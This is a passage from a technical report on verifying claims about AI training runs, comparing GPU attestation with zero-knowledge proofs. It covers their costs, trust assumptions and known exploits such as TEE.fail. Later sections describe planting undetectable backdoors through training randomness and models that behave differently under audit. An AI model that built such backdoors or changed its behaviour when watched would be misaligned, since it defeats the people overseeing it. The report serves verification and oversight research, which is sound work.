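Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this case, but the delay can be roughly estimated. If several servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model, every GPU has to send about 20 GB of 16-bit gradients per step. This normally takes 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit network card. At 10 GB per second it takes 2 seconds, which would add more than 10 percent to a 14-second step unless the transfer overlaps with computation. In another of their tests, the encrypted connection reached only 3.5 GB per second, and at that speed the transfer would take almost 6 seconds.

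A newer standard, TDISP, would bring the network card into the protected area and allow direct transfers again. The servers that Asad and Grunseid tested don't support it yet.

### From one GPU to a rack

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet work across multiple GPUs, citing an earlier proposal for AI hardware, but the claim was already out of date. Accounts differ partly because NVIDIA has used several modes with different levels of protection.

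On the older H100 and H200 GPUs, the regular confidential mode covers only one GPU. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe mode, which puts eight GPUs and the four switches between them into one confidential virtual machine and attests them together. But this mode doesn't encrypt the connections between the GPUs, so it gives weaker protection against someone with access to the hardware.

The August release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list only single-GPU support for the B200. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that the connections between GPUs disappeared in confidential mode, and later that eight-GPU systems worked. Corvex announced a production deployment in March 2026. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and Asad and Grunseid's measurements confirm that training works on eight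 B200s.

Eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of usable memory. Training with the Adam optimiser commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, so a 405-billion-parameter model would need about 6.5 TB, not counting activations. This is consistent with *AViD Workshop 2026*, which judges current confidential computing typically unsuitable for large-scale training.

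NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a whole rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA claims near-native performance on these racks but gives no training benchmark to support it. A run on 16,000 GPUs would need 223 racks, so the connections between racks would remain a problem.

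On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier model developers use dedicated servers at outside providers without exposing their models and data, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA says the model's owner operates and verifies the environment, while the infrastructure provider remains outside the trusted boundary. This protects the developer from the provider, but a regulator has to guard against the developer, so the regulator needs to verify the environment itself rather than rely on the developer's check.

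### Who has to be trustworthy

A valid report is good evidence only if several parties have done their jobs:

| Party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chip designers, here Intel and NVIDIA | A flaw or a backdoor lets the operator change protected memory without changing the measurement |
| Manufacturers | Someone copies a key at the factory and signs reports for runs that never took place |
| Firmware signers | A signed update produces false measurements |
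| Certificate and attestation services | The service approves a machine with altered firmware or a stolen key |
| Key service | It sends decryption keys to an unprotected machine and exposes the data or weights |
| Whoever controls physical access | Someone extracts a key or tampers with the hardware |

A failure of the key service threatens secrecy but doesn't by itself make a false training report valid, whereas a failure of any of the others could. A verifier can reduce its dependence on NVIDIA's attestation service by checking the certificates and reference values itself, but both still come from NVIDIA. On Vera Rubin, NVIDIA designs the CPUs as well as the GPUs, which removes Intel from the list but means that a single company's mistake can affect both halves of the report.

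Flaws in such designs are common enough to matter. Ansari lists several attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, on SGX, Intel's earlier technology for isolating single programs. If researchers break a cryptographic algorithm that is built into the chip, the owner may have to buy new chips. But after a software attack, the verifier can demand newer firmware, which is why the attestation report includes a version number.

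### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker could use physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to obtain attestation keys from Intel servers. The attacker could then run GPU work outside any protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. The firmware was up to date and the machine had the highest trust status, so a verifier who checked both would have had no reason to reject the report.

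Every field in the worked report could therefore be false even though all the signatures are valid. A developer with such a key could train on undeclared data and sign a report that contains the expected measurement and the commitment to an approved dataset. Reading the training program's source code wouldn't help the verifier, because that program may never have run.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a server with a Xeon 6. Intel maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for its products. Chuang and colleagues, who also successfully attacked AMD's equivalent of TDX, report that AMD takes the same position.

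Intel's notice offers no fix, and the company told Chuang and colleagues that it can't solve the underlying problem on current processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. The researchers expect the threat to persist for the foreseeable future. Some blockchain services that depend on this hardware have responded by checking whether a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or by accepting reports only from particular processors in known locations.

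These measures suit the situation the vendors designed the technology for, in which a customer rents a server and wants protection from the provider's software and from other customers, while the provider guards the building. A physical attack would require the provider or its staff to act against the customer.

When a developer trains on its own machines, it both makes the claim about the training run and controls the building. It can open a server in private, take as much time as it needs and hire specialists. The equipment for this costs almost nothing compared with the run itself. Checking that the server is in a known data centre doesn't help if the developer owns the data centre. Renting doesn't always separate the two roles. SpaceXAI, for example, is among the cloud providers on Tech Edition's list and also has its own AI models to protect.

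A verifier can get some of this separation back by having someone else guard the machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions enclosures that prevent or at least record physical attacks, and external measurements, such as power consumption, that don't depend on the chips' signatures. It describes attestation from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state as likely to be insufficient on its own.

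Ansari argues that hardware for such agreements should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic. Inspectors could seal the servers before a training run and examine the seals afterwards. The verifier would also have to reject reports from any processor outside the sealed servers, since a key from one unsealed machine would be enough to sign a false report.

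## What a cryptographic proof itself asks the verifier to trust

A verifier who checks a cryptographic proof relies on certain mathematical problems being hard, on a hash function behaving like a source of random numbers, and on the proof software being free of serious mistakes. Such software has failed several times in systems that protect money. The verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker or whoever guards the servers.

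### Hash functions and elliptic curves

A proof of training is worthless if the developer can change the contents of a commitment afterwards. *zkDL* uses Pedersen commitments, which rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem to prevent this. The developer commits to a number w by publishing g^w × h^r, where g and h are public and r is random. If the developer secretly knew that h = g³, the commitment would equal g^(w + 3r). The trained weight of 1.6, stored as 16, gives g^31 with r = 5, but a weight of 1.0, stored as 10, gives the same value with r = 7. The developer could then open the same commitment as 1.6 for one auditor and 1.0 for another. On a well-chosen elliptic curve, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the exponent relating h to g in a realistic time.

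A large quantum computer could find it. Google's Quantum AI group estimates that the first such machines will break elliptic-curve keys in as little as nine minutes, according to *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits. Nobody has built such a machine, so a proof based on elliptic curves is still good evidence. But a developer who later obtained one could reopen old commitments, and verifiers would need to know that a proof was made before then. The committed weights would stay secret even against unlimited computing power, because for every possible weight some r produces the same commitment.

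Merkle trees rely only on hash functions. The best known quantum attacks speed up the search for two inputs with the same hash, but a longer hash makes up for this.

### Secrets that someone has to destroy

KZG, a popular scheme named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, commits to a polynomial using its value at a secret point, and hides that value in an elliptic curve. If the secret point is 4, the polynomials 2 + 3x and 10 + x both have the value 14 there, so a developer who knows the point can swap one for the other. Someone has to generate the point, publish parameters derived from it and then destroy the point, a procedure called a trusted set-up.

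| Commitment scheme | Secret set-up | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree | None | No known break |
| Pedersen | None, if a public hash generates g and h | The developer can change the contents |
| KZG | Yes | The developer can change the contents |

Some complete proof systems also need a trusted set-up, including Groth16, whose proofs take only 128 bytes. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that several people usually generate the parameters together, each adding a secret random number. The result is safe as long as one of them is honest and destroys their number, so a regulator that took part would need to trust only itself. But half of the procedure is specific to one circuit, so a developer who changed the architecture or the optimiser would generally need to repeat that half.

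The first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, in early 2026, were possible because the operators of a lottery and a payment pool had skipped the last step of the set-up, which let anyone make valid proofs of false claims. An attacker emptied the payment pool, which held 2.9 ether, a cryptocurrency. Well-meaning hackers emptied the lottery before a thief could. zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, values the lottery's funds at about $1.5 million, while Rekt's *DEFAULT SETTINGS* (2026) gives $2.26 million. zkSecurity acknowledges that the same thing could have happened to one of its clients, because clients often don't share their deployment code.

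A developer can take on these assumptions without intending to. SP1, a zkVM from Succinct, builds its proofs mainly from hashes. But the proof Google published with SP1 was a Groth16 proof, so it also depended on elliptic curves and a trusted set-up.

### Challenges from a hash

In the sumcheck example, the verifier drew i = 2 and j = 3, received the polynomial g and then drew k = 4. Under the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover derives these challenges itself. It hashes its commitments and the claim to get i and j, then hashes everything so far, including g, to get k. Anyone can recompute the hashes to check the challenges. The prover must choose g before it knows k, because otherwise it could pick a false polynomial that passes at k. Programmers sometimes break this order by leaving a value out of the hash, which lets the prover choose that value after seeing the challenge.

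A prover working alone can also retry. A forgery in the sumcheck example escaped with a chance of less than 4 in 10,007, and a live verifier would become suspicious after a few failures. With a hash, the developer can change a random string in private and try again, and would succeed after a few thousand attempts. Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, give this bound for a GKR-based system from Google:

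chance of a successful forgery ≤ T × ε + (9/2) × T² / 2^κ

T is the number of hashes the prover can compute, ε is the chance of getting past a single round, and κ is the length of the hash in bits. With a 256-bit hash, the second term is negligible. By the same reasoning, a prover that computes a trillion hashes would have about a one in 18 million chance of getting past Garg and colleagues' protocol, which has a bound of 2^−64.

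The formula assumes that the hash function behaves like a random function, but a real hash function is a short public program that a circuit can contain.

### The 2025 attack

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov base an attack on this difference in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025). For any choice of hash function, they construct a circuit for which a standard GKR-based system accepts a proof of a false output.

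For example, a circuit might have two outputs, which the prover falsely claims are both 0. The verifier treats the outputs as values of a polynomial at x = 0 and x = 1 and compares the true polynomial with the claimed one at a random x. An ordinary circuit can't anticipate this x, but one that contains the hash function can compute it. If x will be 3, the circuit outputs 3 and 2, the values of 3 − x at 0 and 1. This polynomial is 0 at x = 3, just like the claimed one, so the check passes although neither output is 0.

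The attack also works for any function. Given a circuit and a desired false output, the attacker can write a different circuit that computes the same function but lets the false output pass verification. Testing a circuit on many inputs therefore doesn't show that it is safe, so the verifier has to inspect the circuit or write it.

In Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but the situations it covers "highly contrived", and he doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. Google's system, Longfellow, nevertheless has three defences:

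- It proves one specific kind of computation, which doesn't include the hash.
- Its hash function is deeper and has more gates than the circuit, so the circuit has no room to compute it. Khovratovich and colleagues suggested this remedy.
- It appends a long run of zeros to whatever it hashes, which makes each hash take even more computation.

Cascudo and colleagues consider these measures adequate, but they are not entirely independent reviewers. Three of the four work at Ligero Inc., and Longfellow builds on the Ligero proof system.

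### Are training proofs exposed?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the attack on a proof of training, but the known attack's requirements suggest that it wouldn't work against *zkDL* or *VeriLoRA*. Their training circuits contain matrix products, digits and lookups but don't compute the Fiat–Shamir hash, and the verifier knows the training procedure in advance.

Recursive systems such as Kaizen and SUMMER are closer to the dangerous case because their merging circuits run the verifier's program, which recomputes the hashes. The cryptographer Matthew Green also identifies recursive proofs as important to this problem in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering. Longfellow's second defence doesn't carry over well to these systems. If every merge has to compute the previous proof's hash, its own hash must be larger, so a chain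 of a thousand steps would need a thousand hashes, each larger than the last.

A cheating developer would still have to plant the malicious circuit. If the verifier writes the merging circuit, or experts inspect it line by line, the presence of a hash in it is not enough for the known attack to work. The private specification that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose calls for more caution, because the developer writes part of the computation and the auditor can't read that part. The public checker limits what the hidden part can do, but if the underlying zkVM used GKR, someone would need to show that these limits rule out the attack.

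### When the circuit leaves something out

Even a flawless proof system shows only that the prover knows numbers that satisfy the circuit's equations. If the programmer leaves out a required equation, the proof establishes a weaker claim than the verifier thinks.

In the one-weight model, the last truncation divides −60 by 10 to get −6, so the new weight is 10 + 6 = 16. If the programmer left out the range check on the remainder, a developer who wants a weight of 50 can supply the quotient −40 and the remainder 340. The division equation still holds, since −400 + 340 = −60, and the new weight is 10 + 40 = 50. A suitable remainder exists for almost any weight, including one copied from a competitor, so the proof establishes nothing about the training.

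Each such check adds to the proving time, so developers have a reason to remove them. Xue, Zhou and colleagues found in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) that many are unnecessary. Their tool removed an average of a quarter of the constraints from inference circuits and reduced the proving time by a third without weakening the proofs.

Removing constraints from a circuit by hand is risky. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that both numbers lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other, so removing one is harmless, but removing both would allow x = 500 and y = −490.

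The compiler that turns a program into a circuit can also drop constraints. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an automated search for such bugs that feeds false values to the finished circuit. In one bug, the Corset compiler wrongly deleted complex constraints, and in another it omitted constraints needed after a return statement. Reading the source code would not have revealed either bug.

Even if the circuit is correct, a faulty verifier can accept proofs of false statements. *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK*, by the security company OtterSec, reports that the verifier for the cryptocurrency Dusk used some values from the prover without checking them. An attacker could have proved arbitrary false statements and created coins from nothing. In April 2026, Trail of Bits used flaws in Google's proving software to publish a proof that passed verification and claimed a better result than Google's,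 although Trail of Bits had not achieved one. Google has since patched the flaws.

### Open code and independent verifiers

Outsiders can look for such flaws if the developer publishes the verifier and the circuit, but they can't inspect the inside of a chip in the same way. Trail of Bits credits its discovery entirely to Google's decision to release the code with thorough instructions. The flaws didn't affect Google's scientific claims, and the patches make its proof more credible.

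Publishing a proof system's code helps only if someone checks it carefully. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) tested six automated tools on real bugs in circuits written in Circom, a widely used language. Together, the tools found 32 of 70 bugs when the faulty part was tested alone, but only 11 of 56 in complete projects. The paper also mentions a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that stayed hidden for years and could have allowed counterfeiting. Most tools work only on Circom, so they offer little help with custom provers such as zkDL's.

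Using several independent verifiers would reduce the risk further. Checking a Kaizen proof takes so little time that a regulator could run verifiers written by three different teams and accept the proof only if all three accept it. A forgery would then need a mistake that all three share. But none of them would catch a constraint missing from the circuit, because all three check the proof against the same circuit. To guard against that, a second team would have to write its own circuit from the specification, and the developer would have to prove the training twice.

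### What the machine-checked proofs of SP1 cover

Programmers can also use formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that software is correct and having a computer check every step. Lean is a common tool for this, and Anthropic's team wrote FlashProve's verifier in it.

In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify 62 instructions of SP1. SP1 runs programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, and records each executed instruction as a row of numbers. A typical theorem is that if a row satisfies the constraints, the instruction changed the machine's state as the official RISC-V specification requires.

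Succinct disclosed that the theorems assume that the circuits for different instructions fit together, that memory returns the value last written to it, that certain lookup tables are correct, and that the translation of the constraints into Lean is accurate. These are large gaps for a training run. For example, a program could store a weight of 16 and read back 50, and the theorems about individual instructions would all still hold.

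Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, reports further gaps that Succinct had not announced. Only 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs:

| Type of instruction | Announced | Complete and correct | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory premises and so proved nothing |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem, and one theorem excluded some valid inputs |
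| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of them for the wrong operation, and one instruction had no theorem |

Excluding those inputs hid a real bug. For a certain kind of jump, SP1 skipped a step that the specification requires, so it failed on some valid programs. A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the bug. It did not allow forged proofs, and Succinct says it has fixed it. The theorem with contradictory premises came from a copying error, and the instruction itself worked correctly. Gunton warns against treating formal verification as a replacement for testing, audits and independent implementations.

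The cryptography beneath the circuits needs checking too. SP1's proofs are succinct but don't hide the prover's data by themselves. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct used Anthropic's Claude to check VEIL, a method for adding zero-knowledge, whose security rests on 30 pages of arguments that had not been peer-reviewed. The check found one real error. VEIL's secrecy guarantee is slightly weaker than its paper had claimed, though the difference doesn't matter in practice. People still had to check that the formal definitions captured the intended meaning. Some of Claude's definitions gave a malicious prover less information than a real one would have, so a theorem based on them can be correct without showing that the system is secure.

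A proof of pre-training in a zkVM would need checks beyond these. The proposal from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues depends on new circuits for floating-point multiplication and rounding, which the SP1 theorems don't cover. It also depends on the checker program, which could be faulty even if the zkVM correctly proves that it ran.

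## Costs and guarantees compared on one training claim

Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model's weights on a particular dataset with a particular loss. A proof of training or an attested run can support this claim. For language models, the measured proofs take more than a hundred times as long as the training steps they cover, while attestation slows training by 11 to 24 percent on a single server. The two methods also require the verifier to trust different people.

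### Time, size and hardware

Most systems prove single training steps. Confidential-DPproof, which Liang and colleagues include in their own comparison, is one exception. It proves a whole training run with differential privacy, and the verifier has to stay online for all 100 hours. The table omits zkLLMPoT and FlashProve because they don't cover training.

| System | Model | Unit proved | Prover time | Proof size | Hardware |
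|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 weights | One pass over 262,144 records | 4,208 s, plus an offline phase | About 350 MB | One processor thread |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression, 41,000 parameters | Whole run | 100 hours | None to pass on | — |
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | One step on 64 images, in a block of 1,024 steps | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | One A100 |
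| Kaizen | 10 million | One step on 16 images | 15 min | 1.63 MB for the run | — |
| SUMMER | 12 million | One step | 70.1 s | 165 kB for the run | — |
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million | One step on one image | 47.5–328 s | 9 kB | Rented cloud server |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion, nearly all frozen | One step on one text | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | One 80 GB A100 |
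| VFT | Not named | One step on 64 texts | 16.8–31.2 s | 220 kB, or 4.1 MB for the run | Four 80 GB GPUs |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion | One sampled step on 2,048 tokens | 7 hours, projected | 200 kB for all samples, projected | 1,024 GPUs |
| Attested training | 41 billion | One step | No proof, but the step takes 15.8 s instead of 13.95 s | A signed report | Eight B200s |

The models, hardware and units differ too much for a ranking. Later papers also report different times for the same experiment. For the logistic regression of Garg and colleagues, Liang and colleagues list 3,690 seconds for commitments and 600 for proving, which together are close to the 4,208 seconds in the table. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which describes a way to check training by repeating it, gives 72 seconds for training and proof together,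 too low by a factor of almost 60.

### One pass over 50,000 examples

The costs are easier to compare for the same amount of data. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that zkDL used, has 50,000 training images. One pass over that many examples takes 3,125 steps at a batch size of 16 and 782 steps at a batch size of 64.

| System | Calculation | Proving time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 782 × 0.86 s | 11 minutes |
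| Garg and colleagues | 4,208 s × 50,000 / 262,144 | 13 minutes |
| VFT, rank 8 | 782 × 16.8 s | 3.6 hours |
| ZkAudit, lowest precision | 50,000 × 47.5 s | 27 days |
| Kaizen | 3,125 × 15 min | 33 days |
| VeriLoRA, 13 billion parameters | 50,000 × 249 s | 144 days |

An image classifier usually needs many passes. At 33 days each, 100 passes would take Kaizen about nine years on one prover. Liang and colleagues also list 218 seconds per step for Kaizen's commitments, separately from the 882 seconds for proving. If the 218 seconds are in addition to the proving time, a single pass takes about 40 days.

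Proving a narrower claim can take less time. VeriDP, a system reviewed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, certifies that each training step limited the influence of every example and added the promised noise. It needs 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, or about five hours to five days for 50,000 examples.

Fine-tuning runs are often short, so proving them is more practical. At 250 seconds per step, VeriLoRA needs 69 hours to prove 1,000 steps, or more than nine days if the prover has to renew all commitments at every step.

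The length of the text matters too. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes new measurements of VeriLoRA's public code, made on an 80 GB A100 with a model of 7 billion parameters:

| Text length | Proving | Verification | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38 s | 11.6 s | 0.59 s |
| 512 tokens | 76 s | 17.7 s | 0.15 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 39.7 s | 0.12 s |

Longer texts take less time per token because opening the commitments to the frozen weights takes about 11.5 seconds at any length. Verification took 39.7 seconds per step, far longer than the 2.23 seconds that Liao and colleagues reported for a model of this size. At that rate, checking 1,000 steps would take 11 hours. Memory can also rule out a proof. The same step on a 13-billion-parameter model used up to 56 GB, so it needed the larger 80 GB version of the GPU. The two papers appear to share an author,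 Taotao Wang, so this is not an independent check.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives the proof time as 11,100 times that of an ordinary training step on 2,048 tokens. That would mean an ordinary step takes 0.023 seconds, which is too fast for the whole model. A forward and backward pass through 7 billion parameters on 2,048 tokens takes about 57 trillion operations, and an A100 needs at least 0.18 seconds for that at its theoretical peak. If the 253-second proof covers the whole model, it takes at most about 1,400 times as long as the step. The 11,100 figure may be higher because its baseline covered only one of the model's layers.

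### Scaling the overhead to a $100 million run

Multiplying these overheads by the cost of a large training run gives a rough estimate of what each method would cost, although nobody has tested any of them on a run of that size.

| Method | Overhead | Added to a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested training | 11–24% | $11–24 million | Measured on one server |
| Hash chain with a few sampled proofs | 2–10%, plus $326,000 | $2–10 million | Mostly projected for 405 billion parameters |
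| Proof of every LoRA step | 137–312 times | $14–31 billion | Measured with 3 billion parameters |
| Proof of every step at Baker and colleagues' estimate | 500,000 times | $50 trillion | Calculated from a proof of inference |

The $50 trillion figure is the least reliable, because it depends on how many tokens zkLLM's proof covered. But even if proving cost 137 times as much as training, no developer could afford to prove every step of a frontier run.

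The sampled proofs seem to add the least overhead, but they leave nearly all training steps unproved. Attestation covers every step with overhead that a large developer could absorb, although it would probably be higher across the many servers of a frontier run.

### What the verifier gets for the money

| | Proof of training | Attested training |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence fixes | Data, random numbers, procedure and final weights | Firmware and launched code, plus whatever data, settings and weights the program reports |
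| What stays hidden from the verifier | Data, weights and intermediate values, but usually not the architecture or the loss | Data and weights, but someone has to read the code |
| Whom the verifier trusts | Whoever wrote and checked the circuit and the verifier | Whoever checked the training program, plus the chip makers and whoever guards the machines |
| Effect of physical access to the machines | None on whether a false claim passes | An attacker can extract a signing key |
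| Checking after a key leaks | No signing key to leak, although some proof systems have a secret set-up | Old reports need separate evidence of their date |
| Arithmetic | Usually fixed-point | The GPU's own floating-point |

A proof gives more direct evidence for the last part of the claim, "under this loss", because it would always fail if the training used a different loss. An attestation report covers the loss only if the measured code or the reported settings determine it.

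A zero-knowledge proof hides the data and weights from the verifier but not from the owner of the machine that generates the proof, because the prover needs every value used in the training run. A developer who rents GPUs for proving would therefore expose the model to the GPUs' owner. Running the prover inside a TEE would prevent this. If someone then broke into the TEE, the data and weights might leak, but the verifier would still reject a false proof.

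If an attestation key leaks, genuine reports become hard to tell from forgeries. Suppose a developer finishes a training run in March and publishes a hash of the attestation report in a public register in April. In June, the processor's signing key leaks, and anyone who has it can now sign a report and date it to March. The hash shows that the developer's report existed before the leak. But it doesn't rule out forgery if the developer itself extracted the key in February, as TEE.fail showed to be possible, because the developer could then have signed a false report before registering it in April. A valid zero-knowledge proof from March remains reliable after any such attack on the chip, as long as the underlying cryptography holds.

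Attestation has the practical advantage of working with floating-point arithmetic, so the report applies to the weights the developer trained and not to a fixed-point version of them. Training directly in integers would give proofs the same advantage, and the prover would not have to recompute everything. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites evidence that small language models give much the same outputs with 12-bit integers, but it is still unknown whether integers are accurate enough for training.

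Attestation also does not protect against chip errors. If a GPU miscalculates one product and the error goes undetected, the processor will still sign a report on the resulting weights. A proof of every step would fail until the developer corrected the error.

### What neither method establishes

**Correct labels.** Allen and colleagues illustrate the limits of trusted computing with a program that fetches a weather report from a website. The program can show that the report came from that site, but not that it is raining. Similarly, a publisher's signature can show that a training record came from the publisher, but not that the publisher had the right to license the text.

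**No discarded runs.** Suppose 5 percent of random seeds lead to a model that passes a fairness test. A developer who trains 20 models has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one that passes, and can then submit evidence for that model alone. Requiring developers to register every run before it starts would help only if they can't train in secret.

Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks: checking the computing that developers declare, and making sure no undeclared computing takes place. A proof or attestation report for one run addresses only the first task. Chips that logged everything they did could help with the second, but Baker and colleagues point to unsolved technical problems and the risk of untrustworthy suppliers. Their other sources of evidence are devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff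 and national intelligence.

The evidence does not rule out later training. One more training step would move the weight in the one-weight model from 1.6 to 1.66, and the evidence for 1.6 would remain valid even if the developer gave customers the new model.

A proof of inference can tie the model in use to the commitment c_M, and a proof of training can in turn strengthen the proof of inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider keeps the stated architecture and parameter count but chooses weights that reduce the work to that of a much smaller model, and the inference proof is still valid. If the provider also had to prove that the same weights came from training on real data with random initial weights, it could not simply write them by hand.

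**Good behaviour.** A model trained correctly on text that contains dangerous instructions may repeat them. Tests of the finished model can find such problems, but Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, warn that software can behave differently under audit, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. A proof that a model passed a test doesn't protect against this, because the model can pass and still behave differently elsewhere.

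### A backdoor from the stated algorithm

A developer can follow the stated algorithm on the stated data and still produce a backdoored model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few details of their applications, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves them.

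One of their constructions uses random Fourier features, a method that multiplies the inputs by random numbers, takes cosines of the results and trains only the weights on those cosines. The developer tampers only with the random numbers.

In a simplified version with one input x, the two features are cos(2π × 0.5x) and cos(2π × 1.5x), and training gives them weights of 2 and 1:

| Input | First feature | Second feature | Output |
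|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 2.49 |
| x = 1.1 | −0.95 | −0.59 | −2.49 |

If a positive output means approval, adding 1 to x swaps approvals and rejections. This holds for any x and any trained weights, because with 0.5 and 1.5, adding 1 rotates every angle by an odd number of half-turns.

The pattern is easy to see with a single input, but with hundreds the developer can hide it in a secret combination of inputs, and a small change can trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish such a model from an honest one, even with access to the weights, the data and the random numbers. Their proof assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard. They give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units but leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

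A developer can prove M = L(D, s) for such a model, because they did run L on D with the random numbers s. The model would also pass attestation if the measured program takes its random numbers from the developer.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one is honest.

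If the verifier's seed determines all the random numbers used in training, the developer cannot hide a pattern in them. The verifier should send the seed only after the developer has committed to the data and settings, because a developer who knew the seed in advance could choose the data and settings to suit it.

The developer and verifier can also create the seed together without the verifier learning it. Suppose the developer commits to the binary number 1011, and the verifier replies with 0110. The seed has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ, which gives 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because the developer commits before seeing the verifier's number and the verifier replies without seeing the developer's. The proof must then show that training used the seed produced by the committed number and the verifier's reply.

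With either kind of seed, the verifier still has to count abandoned runs. Goldwasser and colleagues consider their remedies suitable only when the developer supplies only computing power. A developer that also contributes expertise, and so chooses the architecture, the loss or the data, has other places to hide a backdoor.

In another construction, the developer uses a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to a finished model. A proof of the entire training would expose this, because the altered model no longer matches the output of L. But such a backdoor can survive further gradient descent, so a proof of fine-tuning will not reveal one that is already in the base model.

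### Attesting the run and proving samples

Combining the two methods can cover every step with little extra computation and still provide some protection against a compromised chip. The attested program would commit to the weights after each step, and the processor would sign the complete list of commitments. The verifier would then choose a few steps at random, and the developer would prove those in zero knowledge.

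Proving ten of 1,000 fine-tuning steps, at 803 seconds each, would take 2.2 hours, while proving all of them would take more than nine days. If the developer had extracted the signing key and trained on undeclared data in half of the steps, a sample of ten would miss every false step less than once in 1,000 attempts. If only one step were false, the sample would miss it 99 percent of the time. But the developer would first have to break into the hardware, which would be unnecessary if sampling were the only safeguard.

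The attested run in this design uses floating-point arithmetic, so a fixed-point proof of a sampled step would produce slightly different weights. The verifier would have to either tolerate small differences, which leaves the same room for cheating as VFT's tolerances, or require a floating-point proof, which would take far more computation.

A system described in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* uses trusted hardware only to check random samples of the training computation. During fine-tuning, the developer commits to the numbers that pass between blocks of the model. A TEE later repeats randomly chosen blocks and compares the results. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 percent. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the developer had to store 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 training examples, or roughly 9 to 15 TB for 100,000 examples. Because the TEE repeats only small parts of the work,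 it could be kept in a building that the developer doesn't control, which would make it much harder for the developer to attack it physically. But the developer would then have to trust the building's owner not to attack the TEE and steal its secrets.

*Training Witnesses* avoids special chips. Its program fingerprints the weights at every step by multiplying each weight matrix by a few fixed vectors and hashing the result. It also repeats some steps to check them. For example, the weights 3 and 4 and the vector (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Changing the 4 to 5 gives 5.8, so the fingerprint no longer matches. The weights 7 and 1 would also give 5, but both weights have changed. With large matrices and more vectors, a change has to affect many weights to leave the fingerprint intact, which makes it easier to detect by repeating the step.

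On a model with about 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19 percent to the training time and 11 percent to the memory. The guarantee is statistical, so a false step that the program never re-runs may go unnoticed. The program runs on the developer's own machine, and *Training Witnesses* assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate it, because its code is deliberately hard to read. Such obfuscation is a weaker basis for trust than cryptography, and determined attackers might overcome it. Running the program in a zkVM would remove the assumption but take much longer.

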